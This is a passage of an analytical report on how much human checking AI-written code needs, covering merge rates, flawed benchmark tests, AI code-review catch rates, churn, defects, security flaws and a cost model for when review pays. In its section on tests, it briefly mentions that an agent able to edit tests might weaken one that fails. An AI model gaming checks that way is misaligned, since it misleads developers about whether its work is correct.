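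In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates, and the share of changes that meet every essential criterion may be higher. The tasks also differ from METR's, so the results can't show whether the gap has narrowed. But they suggest that autumn 2026 models still often produce code that a maintainer would send back. Hong (2026) reports a similar result for a broader range of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of six recent models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two led its benchmark index.

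Records of real merges are not clearly a better measure, because they depend on who has permission to merge. In the five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines, 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's were merged. In one of these projects, human authors merged 136 of their own 145 changes that nobody else had approved, while only 8 of 97 unapproved agent changes were merged. Third parties approved a smaller share of agent changes overall (35% against 53%), but once approved, agents' and people's changes were merged at almost the same rate. Prejudice may also affect merges, since the same edit in another project stalled under a bot's account but was merged under a person's name. METR's maintainers were less open to that kind of bias because they did not know who had written the code.

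### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests requires a function name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Another set covers three bugs, although the description mentions only one. The share is probably lower for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with.

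METR found fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers reviewed failed attempts on 27 issues and would have accepted a failed change for only one of them. The two findings are compatible because maintainers can find working code unacceptable, and neither group of problems was a random sample.

In a team's own codebase, when an overly strict test fails, a developer has to find out whether the code or the test is wrong. If an agent can edit the tests, the developer also has to check that it did not simply weaken the one that failed.

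High benchmark scores may also overstate what tests can assure because models can draw on memory of the problems, which they can't do with a team's private code. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could recall details of some SWE-bench problems or their solutions from training.

### How much AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer typically receives the changed lines, a description and perhaps some surrounding code. It can comment on structure and readability as well as faults, without anyone having to write a test first. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform.

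LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, ran the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey that Kerner describes. In it, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Only 22% said their organisation tracks defects that get past review, so few organisations are likely to know what their AI reviewers miss.

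Public records suggest that AI agents often review code without a human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a 2026 study of GitHub pull requests, found that AI agents were the only recorded reviewers for 58% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review. The share was almost as high for human-written ones, at 53%. People may have read some of these changes without leaving a comment.

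*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a reviewer's performance with two numbers. Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of its comments that point to a real problem.

Researchers and companies have measured AI reviewers' catch rates in several ways. Anthropic checked whether an automated Claude reviewer would have caught the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known bugs in open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then tested whether AI reviewers noticed them there. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) is a GitHub benchmark built from representative pull requests. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes its own notes, looked up the benchmark's leading result in October 2026. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor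 benchmarks itself, and wins* compares two tests of the review tool Greptile on the same five codebases.

| AI reviewer | What it had to find | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude reviewer | Bugs behind past claude.ai incidents | About a third |
| GPT-5.2, revising its own review | Known bugs in CR-Bench-v2 | 33% |
| Gemini Code Assist | Known bugs in CR-Bench-v2 | 8% |
| Copilot Code Review | Confirmed problems in ReviewBench | 26% |
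| Greptile, tested by its maker | Bugs in five codebases | 82% |
| Greptile, tested by a competitor | Bugs in the same five codebases | 45% |

The Greptile results show that scores depend heavily on who runs the test. DeepSource is also a vendor and stands to gain from casting doubt on its rivals' figures, but a drop from 82% to 45% is hard to attribute to chance, even with only about 50 cases. Apart from Greptile, the best reviewers in the table catch between a quarter and a third of the problems.

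A third is a better result than it may seem, because developers had already missed the bugs in Anthropic's analysis and in CR-Bench-v2 in whatever checks they made at the time. Catch rates on such bugs measure what an AI reviewer could add to human review, not whether it would catch more or fewer errors than a person if it worked alone. But Pereira and colleagues left out bugs that a reviewer could not have inferred from the code change, which probably raises the catch rate. GPT-5.2 caught 46% of the most serious bugs.

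These tests mostly involve a single reading, but a substantial change often goes through several rounds of comments and revisions. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested existing AI review tools over multiple rounds, and the tools missed many of the defects.

The most capable model in CR-Bench-v2 was GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better. However, Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, report that GPT-6 Astra raised the number of labelled bugs caught in CodeRabbit's evaluation by only about 4%. This is one vendor's early result, and the gain may be larger with other tools.

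### False alarms

An AI reviewer saves time only if it catches bugs without raising too many false alarms. The Copilot entry in the table has a precision of 87.8%, so about one comment in eight is a false alarm. Anthropic gives no equivalent figure for its reviewer, so we can't tell how much work its comments create.

An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most known bugs. In CR-Bench-v2, 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, yet it found only 8% of the known bugs. Some of those comments may have identified other real faults, but a team that judges the tool by whether its comments are sensible could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches.

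False alarms also become a larger share of an AI reviewer's comments as the code improves. Suppose the reviewer catches a third of errors and raises a false alarm on five of every hundred changes. If 30 of the hundred contain an error, it makes ten correct comments and five false ones. If only three contain an error, it makes one correct comment and still five false ones. If a developer takes ten minutes to check each comment, the time spent per error found rises from 15 minutes to an hour. Developers who keep finding nothing wrong may also stop reading the comments carefully and miss the correct one.

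### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

Two checks work best together when they miss different errors. A model that reviews its own code may miss the errors it made while writing it. For example, if it learned something false about a software library, it may use the library incorrectly and then fail to flag the mistake. A different model might not have learned the same error.

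Both models may also lack the same information. If nobody has written down whether an invoice stamped midnight on the 31st belongs to this month, a second model can't determine that any better than the first. It can flag the ambiguity, but a person has to resolve it. Paul Nashawaty, an analyst whom Kerner quotes, advises against using the agent that wrote the code as the final validator. A second agent given the same incomplete request would only partly address this concern.

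The catch rates in the table are weak evidence of how strong the correlation is, because people probably wrote most of the code being reviewed. Anthropic attributes the code behind its past incidents to its engineers, and the issues in CR-Bench-v2 come from a 2023 benchmark, made before coding agents were common. A model may catch a smaller share of its own mistakes than of people's. A second look by the same model can still help. When Pereira and colleagues had four models criticise and revise their own reviews, all four caught more bugs, with gains of about 3 to 13 percentage points.

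Shared blind spots affect safety and time differently. In the earlier accounting example, 30 of every 100 fixes are wrong, the developer's check misses three of them, and a fix averages 44.8 minutes. If an AI reviewer that catches a third of errors then reads each change, it finds one of the three remaining errors, and the average falls by only 0.6 minutes.

Now suppose the AI reviewer goes first, and the agent corrects whatever it finds without human help. Ten of the 30 errors are gone before the developer starts checking, and the average falls to 38.2 minutes. Even if the AI reviewer catches only errors that the developer would have found anyway, the average is 38.8 minutes. Correlation with the developer barely reduces the time saved, but the same three errors still get through. (These figures leave out false alarms, which could lead the agent to "correct" code that was right.)

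AI review therefore saves more time before human review than during or after it. This may partly explain why reviewers who used AI at the company Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied found it no easier to keep up. The developer in the example still spends 15 minutes checking each change.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Even a very good AI reviewer can only give an opinion. To get a guarantee, an author can write a precise statement and its proof in a formal language, then use a proof checker such as Lean to confirm that every step follows by the rules of logic. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read it to know that the statement is true. But a person still has to read the statement, along with the definitions and assumptions behind it, to make sure that it expresses what the author meant.

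AI-written mathematics from the autumn of 2026 shows how much reading this can save. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). A proof checker would reject a step that works only with the wrong sign. But if the statement itself has the wrong sign, the checker may accept a valid proof of something the author did not intend.

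According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. To be sure of a result in the other 400 or so, a mathematician has to go through the argument.

Even a short theorem statement can take expert knowledge to understand. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Two months later, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*). A computer can check both proofs, but a reader has to notice the condition about the outside force and understand why it matters to see that the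 results answer different questions.

Experts may also want to know more than whether the statement is true. OpenAI's October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined had already been checked by computer when it came out. A committee of five outside experts still examined it before accepting it in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee criticized OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work behind the proof, which is something a proof checker doesn't test for.

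### Why ordinary software is harder to specify

A program can be proved correct too, if someone states exactly what it must do. For the invoice export, a first attempt might require every invoice from the month to appear in the spreadsheet. A program that exports every invoice the firm has ever issued would satisfy this. Adding "and no others" rules that out but still allows the same invoice to appear twice. The specification also has to settle the midnight question, the rounding of amounts and the layout of the columns. It may be as long as the code, and a person has to write and check it.

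Mathematicians avoid much of this work because they share definitions refined over many years. The rules of an accounting program may exist nowhere else, and they can change whenever the tax law does, so full specifications of ordinary software are rare. Proof saves the most reading when a short statement covers a long argument or a lot of code.

Some programming tasks do have a short specification. When a developer rewrites a program only to make it faster, the old version can serve as the specification. Cognition describes such a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent must write a much faster replacement for part of a software library. Automatic tests compare the two versions' outputs on selected inputs, whereas a proof could cover every input. Neither would show whether the new code is easy to maintain. For example, the two ways of printing a long warning in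 FrontierCode produce identical output, so a proof about the output would hold for both.

A short statement could also help with the invoice fix by requiring everything except the export to behave exactly as before. A failed proof would then have revealed the damage to the tax report, even though nobody had thought to mention that report. But if the tax report had also been leaving out the last invoice because it relied on the same faulty date function, a change that repaired both would violate the statement. A person would then have to decide whether the tax report was supposed to change.

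## Churn, defects and security flaws after the code is accepted

Suppose neither the tests nor the reviewers notice the damage to the tax report. The day after the merge, the developer could still revert the change in a few minutes. By January, other parts of the program may rely on the altered date function, so reverting it would break them. Firms will also have sent in wrong reports that someone has to correct. The longer a fault stays hidden, the larger *L* becomes in the time account.

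Hardly anyone records *L* itself. Researchers instead count events that often go with later work, and each count leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses or misreads |
|---|---|---|
| Build failures | Changes that don't compile or that fail automated checks | An agent may repair these in minutes without human help |
| Churn | New code that developers soon rewrite or delete | It includes planned improvements and leaves out faults that surface later |
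| Reverts | Merged changes that the team undoes | Teams often repair a fault with a second fix instead |
| Bug reports | Faults that somebody noticed and wrote down | The number depends on how many people use the software |
| Static-analysis warnings | Patterns that a checking program recognises as risky or untidy | Some are false alarms, and tidy code can still do the wrong thing |
| Outages | Failures that stop a service | They are rare, and one outage can have several causes |

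A team may revert fewer changes because its code has improved or because nobody uses the new features.

### AI-written C++ in production

In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google (2026) follow code from the editor to the running program. They studied 3.52 million changes that engineers at a large technology company submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Their detailed comparisons cover C++, a language companies use for programs that need to run fast.

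Most studies have to infer from a finished change whether AI wrote it. At this company, the editing tools record whether a person typed each byte or a completion tool, chat or agent produced it. The researchers then carry these labels over to the final version of the code. If AI wrote 70% of a line that triggers a warning, AI is assigned 0.7 of the warning and people 0.3. The method pools simple completions with agents and old models with new ones, so it cannot show how good any particular tool is. Over the year, AI's share of new code with a known origin rose from 29% to 69%.

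| Outcome | AI-written changes relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Build failures | About 1.3x |
| Faults such as memory errors, detected while the program runs | About 1.3x |
| Review threads that block a change until someone resolves them | 1.92x |
| Review comments | 1.39x |
| Rounds of review | 1.24x |
| Time to merge | 1.19x |
| Reverts | About 0.9x |

These ratios are not adjusted for the size of a change. The median AI-written change has 89 lines, and the median human-written one has 33. If comments rose in proportion to length, AI-written changes would get about 2.7 times as many, so reviewers may well comment less on each line of AI code. The ratios show that AI-written changes take more work to review, but not that the code is worse per line.

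The lower revert rate is more surprising, since a larger change has more room for error. Tran and colleagues think that automated checks and reviewers catch the fatal errors before the code goes into use, which fits the extra build failures and blocking threads. But AI-written changes also contain a larger share of new code, which is less likely to break features that people already use, and developers may write the riskiest changes themselves. If a fault took months to surface, developers would probably fix it rather than revert the change, so it wouldn't count toward the revert rate.

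The researchers also counted static-analysis warnings per thousand lines of submitted code, to control for size. AI-written code had 23% more warnings about efficiency and 8% more about maintainability, but 6% fewer about correctness and safety. Two groups of warnings account for 82% of the excess. Nearly all of the first group concerns header files, which tell one part of a C++ program what another part contains. Much of the second concerns code that copies data when it could pass the original. AI-written code also used about twice as many loops as human-written code and called the standard library less often, so it reimplemented what the library's well-optimised code already does.

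The computing power used by mostly AI-written functions grew by 31% over the year, compared with 25% for mostly human-written ones, and their memory use grew by 36%, compared with 25%, which makes the software more expensive to run. Relative to each group's starting point, the mostly AI-written functions ended the year using about 5% more computing power and 8% more memory than the mostly human-written ones. The comparison covered functions that developers had edited about equally often, but some of the gap may still come from differences in what the functions do. Larger computing bills don't directly take up engineers' time, although engineers may later spend time making the code faster.

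Better instructions can remove some of the inefficiency. Tran and colleagues deleted the contents of 50 functions that had efficiency warnings and had a coding agent rewrite them. The new versions averaged 1.26 warnings with ordinary instructions and 1.12 with feedback on the specific problems. Their efficiency score, where 0.5 means as efficient as the original, rose from 0.29 to 0.39. The researchers take this as evidence that the weaknesses come from how companies set up the tools rather than from the limits of the models. The improvement partly supports this, but even with feedback the new versions were on average less efficient than the originals.

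### GitClear and the rise in churn

Much of the concern about what happens to AI-written code after it is merged comes from GitClear. Its report *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) analysed 153 million changed lines and found that churn within two weeks rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023. It also forecast that churn would reach 7.1% in 2024, double the 2021 level, based on a curve that GPT-4 fitted to the earlier years.

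GitClear did not know which lines AI had written, so it assumed that the share of developers using Copilot was zero in 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. It found a correlation of 0.98 between that share and churn, but two quantities that both rise can easily correlate that strongly when there are only three yearly values. Changes in GitClear's customers or in the kind of software they were building could also have raised churn. GitClear sells tools that measure code quality, so it benefits if managers worry about code quality.

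The company's later work comes closer to linking churn with AI use. Harding's *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (2026) used records from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code to sort 2,172 developer-weeks by how much AI the developer used. Regular users churned 87 lines a week and non-users nine, a ratio of 9.4 before rounding. Regular users also produced 4.2 times as much, so their churn per unit of output was a little over twice as high.

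Even that gap may come largely from who uses AI. Harding points out that heavy users are more often senior engineers or work at startups, where people try ideas quickly and discard many of them. When he compared regular users with themselves a year earlier, their output had risen by only about 25%, so AI did not cause most of the fourfold difference in output. The same reasoning applies to churn, because a developer at a startup would probably rewrite more code than one at a bank even if neither used AI.

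GitClear's newest analysis covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), Harding calls it encouraging that churn had risen "only somewhat". He now worries most about duplicated code and the neglect of old code, which may take up developers' time for years without raising two-week churn.

### Following lines of code for months

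Two academic papers tested whether AI-written code is disposable by following individual lines after the merge. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that developers had changed or deleted 9.6% of human-written lines within 14 days, compared with 8.3% of lines from agents that a developer supervises, such as Copilot and Codex, and 12.0% of lines from Devin, which works more independently. These differences are far smaller than the ninefold gap between GitClear's groups of developers.

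Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, did a similar analysis of 182 projects where agents contribute regularly. Both teams report hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which AI-written and human-written lines change at any given moment after the merge. A ratio of 1.2 means that the rate is 20% higher for AI-written lines.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Xia and Miller |
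|---|---|---|
| End of the period studied | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Hazard ratio for any change (95% confidence interval) | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) |
| Bug fixes | No clear difference | 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16) |
| Who changes the agents' code | People make 88% of the commits that change it | Agents make nearly half of the line changes |

Neither study supports the idea that developers soon throw most AI-written code away. The lower ratio that Rahman and colleagues found depends on counting every pull request equally. In their invented example of a project with 100 pull requests, one adds 10,000 lines, all reformatted a week later, and each of the other 99 adds ten lines that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does. When the researchers counted every line equally in their real data, the difference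 between agents and people was no longer significant.

In the second paper, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such choices matter. For supervised agents, nearly every version suggested that their code lasted longer. For Devin, the direction of the result varied between versions, partly because a single pull request contained 41.7% of its lines. Statistical treatment mattered even more. One reorganisation can change thousands of lines in a project, so those lines are not thousands of independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines changing together, only three did, which is no more than chance would produce.

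The disagreement about bug fixes matters more for overhead than the one about changes of any kind, because a bug fix is more clearly rework. Xia and Miller found that within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. At those rates, if a team writes 10,000 lines by hand, bug fixes will change 270 of them. If it switches entirely to agents and produces 44% more code, the increase that Woodruff reports for firms adopting agents, bug fixes will change about 576 lines, more than twice as many. Not all of these lines are necessarily wrong, because a fix can also change correct lines near the fault.

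The studies seem to disagree on this point mainly because they identify bug fixes differently. A commit called "Handle midnight invoices" could be a correction or a new feature. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, agent-written code had a bug-fix ratio of 0.68 when simple keyword rules were applied first and 1.37 when language models sorted the commits. Neither result was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's labels matched a person's very well in a check of 100 commits, so crude rules alone don't explain their finding. But its confidence interval begins only slightly above 1, so the true excess could be small.

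Findings on who repairs the code probably differ because the studies covered different projects and periods. Xia and Miller chose projects with sustained use of agents and followed them into 2026, when agents may have taken on more of the upkeep. Counting lines instead of commits doesn't explain the difference, because agents' share of the changes in Rahman and colleagues' data is even smaller by line. Even where agents do nearly half of the bug fixing, people still have to do the rest and may have to review the agents' fixes.

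Xia and Miller also found large differences between projects. Agent-written code changed more often, relative to human-written code, in projects that merged more of their pull requests without review. This relative rate was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests merged without review. The result fits the idea that time saved on review is later spent on maintenance, but projects that skip review may differ in other ways. The six project characteristics in the study, including the amount of review, together explained only 6% of the variation.

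### Costs that build up in the codebase

Duplicated code can create extra work later even when no line is faulty. If the accounting program has five similar functions for working out which month an invoice belongs to, a developer has to find and change all five when the tax law changes, and missing one creates a new bug. Neither a test nor a revert count would reveal the problem beforehand, because each copy may work perfectly when someone adds it.

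According to LeadDev, GitClear's 2026 analysis found 81% more duplicated code than before AI tools became common. Developers moved existing code 70% less often, which suggests they were reorganising it for reuse less often. Changes to code more than a year old had fallen by 74% since 2023. Code that suppresses errors instead of dealing with their cause had become 47% more common. In the invoice export, such code might skip an invoice with an unreadable date, so the customer gets an incomplete spreadsheet and no error message. If the program stopped with an error instead, it would inconvenience the customer sooner but leave the developer much less to investigate.

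These are trends across all the code that GitClear examined, and AI-assisted commits made up only about a quarter of it. They could partly reflect a shift towards new products, which have little old code to maintain. Xia and Miller summarise stronger evidence from a study of 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a while after adoption, but complexity and static-analysis warnings rose and stayed higher, which eventually slowed the projects down. A trial that ended within a few weeks of adoption would have recorded only the speedup.

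Xia and Miller's own monthly data point the same way, though the effect is modest. When agents had written ten percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. If 20% of commits were corrections before, that would raise the share to just over 21%. The increase was about the same among commits made by people, so people were doing at least some of the extra correction work.

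It is too early to know how much maintenance AI-written code will need over the life of a program. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) puts AI's share of the enterprise code now in production at 1.9%. The group, a consultancy that assesses software for companies, rates AI-written code as harder to maintain than human-written code, especially in large systems. AI's share of newly written code is far higher, at least at the company Tran and colleagues studied, so most of the maintenance on AI-written code still lies ahead. Better agents could make that work easier by merging duplicates and explaining old code, but existing studies are too short to measure this.

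### Delivery speed and instability

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals every year about how their organisations deliver software. TechTarget's *Google DORA* describes the group's two main measures as throughput, which is the speed and efficiency of delivery, and instability, which concerns the quality and reliability of releases. A team that releases every day but often has to rush out repairs has high throughput and high instability.

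In DORA's 2024 survey, organisations that used more AI had lower throughput and less stable delivery. A 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% drop in stability, according to LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025). A year later, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that more AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. By then, 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day (RedMonk, 2025). DORA's 2026 analysis of the returns on AI again linked AI use to instability, according to LeadDev.

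DORA suggests that teams have learned to work faster with AI but have not yet adapted their testing and release systems to the faster pace. The surveys cannot establish this, because respondents describe their own organisations, and a company expanding in a hurry might both adopt AI quickly and release unreliable software. The change in throughput between the two surveys suggests that the effects of AI are not fixed, though the tools and the organisations also changed.

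The survey results seem to conflict with the low revert rate for AI-written C++ and with Chen and Stratton's finding that bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Part of the conflict comes from the different settings. The C++ changes passed through central review and extensive automated checks, and Chen and Stratton studied firms that pay to monitor their engineering, whereas DORA surveys all kinds of organisations. The measures also differ. A release can fail because several sound changes interact badly, or because the team released too much at once, without anyone reverting a particular AI-written change.

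### Security flaws in AI-written code

A security flaw can do far more damage than an ordinary bug, and it may never show up in normal use. A password left readable in a log file, for example, doesn't change what the user sees on the screen. Researchers look for such flaws by giving models test tasks, watching people use AI assistants and scanning real code.

The best-known test tasks come from Veracode, which sells security testing. Each task can be completed securely or insecurely, and Veracode records which kind of code the model produces. In the first round, Veracode (2025) gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models, which introduced a vulnerability 45% of the time. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports a security pass rate of about 55%, essentially unchanged from the first round, although more than 95% of the code was now free of syntax errors.

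The latest round, in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, while six of the models scored between 50% and 53%. Models built specifically for coding averaged 51%. The average for Java tasks was only 30%, even though Java had improved more clearly than any other language. Newer models therefore don't reliably write more secure code, but the best one scored well above the 56% average for all the models Veracode has tested, so that average may not apply to a team using a leading model.

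Veracode chose tasks in which a security mistake is possible, and most code offers fewer such opportunities, so these rates don't show that nearly half of all AI-written code is insecure. They also don't show whether AI does worse than people, who would fail some of the same tasks. The tests score the model's code before a developer, reviewer or automated scanner can reject it.

In an early Stanford experiment, published in 2023, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those who could use an assistant built on an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code than those who worked without it, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The METR developers were similarly mistaken in believing that AI had made them faster. The model in the Stanford experiment is long out of date, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often people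 using today's agents introduce flaws.

Scans of real code give a fairer comparison, because they cover the work that agents and people actually contribute. Xia and Miller ran two scanners on the files each commit changed, before and after the change, and counted the new warnings:

| New warnings | Agents' rate relative to people's |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses, per line of source code | 1.14x |
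| High-severity security weaknesses, per line of source code | 1.51x |
| Outside libraries with known vulnerabilities, per line of the files that list them | 1.10x |
| High-severity vulnerabilities in outside libraries, per line of those files | 1.15x |

All four differences are statistically significant. Scanners raise false alarms and miss flaws that do not match a known pattern, so a higher rate of warnings does not prove an equally higher rate of exploitable flaws. The code counted as human-written may include some that developers copied from a chatbot, which would make the true difference larger than measured.

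Software Improvement Group finds twice as many security risk violations in AI-written code as in human-written code, but at the company in the C++ study, AI-written code had slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety. Much of this disagreement comes from what was measured, since the correctness and safety category consists mostly of misused functions, and only some of those mistakes would help an attacker. Tran and colleagues also counted the warnings left after mandatory review, whereas many of the open-source projects merged some changes without review. Neither team compared older and newer models, so scans of real code do not yet show whether the gap is closing.

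### Flaws that AI finds and repairs

AI tools also find flaws, including old ones in code that people wrote. Michels and colleagues recount that Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl, praised AI in skilled hands for discovering deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had found. But he also received so many worthless AI-written bug reports that, after six years, he closed the project's reward programme for reporting flaws. Each false report took up a maintainer's time even though it contributed no code.

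By April 2026, Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model better than most people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so it gave access only to eleven launch partners and about forty other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure. The restriction let them look for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a repair that breaks nothing else, have it reviewed and get users to install it. Agents can write many of the repairs. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, they wrote nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' code. Automated review can also stop some faults before they enter the codebase, though Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind the company's past incidents.

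None of these studies measures both how many flaws AI adds to a codebase and how many it removes from that same codebase. The balance probably depends on whether a team uses AI to search its code for flaws and has people free to deal with the results. A team that doesn't is worse off than before, because attackers can also use AI to search for flaws, and one that might once have stayed unnoticed for years is now more likely to need an urgent repair.

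## Whether more reliable models need less checking

If agents make fewer mistakes, fewer faults like the one in the tax report will reach customers. But a developer who still spends 15 minutes checking every fix saves no checking time. In the accounting example, an agent that is always right gives a speedup of 2.4x if the developer keeps checking and 6x if the developer stops. Much of the gain from reliability therefore depends on when people can safely stop checking.

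### When a check pays

Without a check, every error gets through, and the expected time is *s* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *L*. A check adds *c* minutes, but the errors it catches take *r* minutes to put right instead of *L*. It saves time overall when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *r*)

The right-hand side is the chance of an error, times the chance that the check catches it, times the minutes that catching it saves.

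In the example, the check takes 15 minutes and catches 90% of errors. A missed error loses 120 minutes and redoing the work takes 60, so each error caught saves 60 minutes. If the agent is right 70% of the time, the check saves an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 = 16.2 minutes, slightly more than it takes. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the check saves an average of only 2.7 minutes, over 12 minutes less than it takes.

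| How often the agent is right | A 15-minute check pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 70% | 116 minutes |
| 95% | 393 minutes |
| 99% | 29 hours |
| 99.9% | 279 hours |

Checking should therefore become unnecessary first for code where mistakes do little harm. Checking for a mislabelled spreadsheet column wouldn't be worthwhile once the agent is right 95% of the time. But if a wrong tax report takes an hour to correct at each of a thousand firms, checking is worthwhile even when the agent is right 99.9% of the time.

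Developers can also do a less thorough check instead of skipping it. Suppose a three-minute look catches half of the errors. If an agent is right 95% of the time, the quick look is the best choice when a missed error leads to between 180 and 660 minutes of lost time. Below that range, not checking is better, and above it, the full check is better.

People seem to follow a rule like this. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. In interviews, they said they tended to delegate tasks that were easy to verify, dull or low-stakes, such as throwaway research code. At the other extreme, Michels and colleagues describe a developer, Steinberger, who runs about a hundred agents on one codebase and doesn't stop to read the code they write.

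The rule is hard to apply in practice because developers can't observe *p* directly. They estimate it from the errors they have found, so someone who stops checking may not notice when the agent does worse on a new kind of task. An occasional check is therefore useful even when it isn't worth doing for the task alone.

### Signs that tasks need less correction

Most of the evidence that overhead per task is falling comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools it measures. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from stepping in 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

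The trend continued into 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude at a falling rate for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirm a fix, which would normally take two to three days.

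A Claude model judged these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Developers who check less find fewer faults to correct, so some of the increase could come from less checking, although a jump of 50 points in six months is hard to explain that way alone.

Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Equal quality would remove one reason for reading AI-written code more closely than other code. It wouldn't by itself end code review, which companies also require for human-written code.

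Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also covers customers, with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. The share of sessions spent mainly on fixing something broken fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. A model classified the sessions from their transcripts, and Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic records of whether code had changed.

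Part of the fall comes from people using Claude Code more for other things. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions to 20%, and operating software grew from 14% to 21%. Without those categories, the share of sessions spent on fixing still falls substantially, from about 43% to 32%. The figures also don't show who wrote the broken code. An agent that repairs its own mistakes while building a feature would reduce the number of separate debugging sessions, and so would users who leave faults for later.

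METR's experiments found a slowdown in early 2025 and a probable speedup later, which also suggests that developers now lose less time per task. There are too few merge rates from the maintainers to show a clear trend.

### Less overhead per task, more overhead per day

A developer can spend less time on each task and still spend more of the day on overhead. Suppose the developer of the accounting program codes for five hours a day, and each task takes an hour by hand. The older agent is right 70% of the time, so the developer delegates two tasks a day and does the rest by hand. The newer agent is right 95% of the time, so the developer delegates every task but keeps checking as before.

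| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead per delegated task | 45 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Delegated tasks per day | 2 | 10.6 |
| Tasks done by hand per day | 3.5 | 0 |
| Developer's overhead per day | 90 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Overhead as a share of coding time | 30% | 100% |
| Finished tasks per day | 5.5 | 10.6 |

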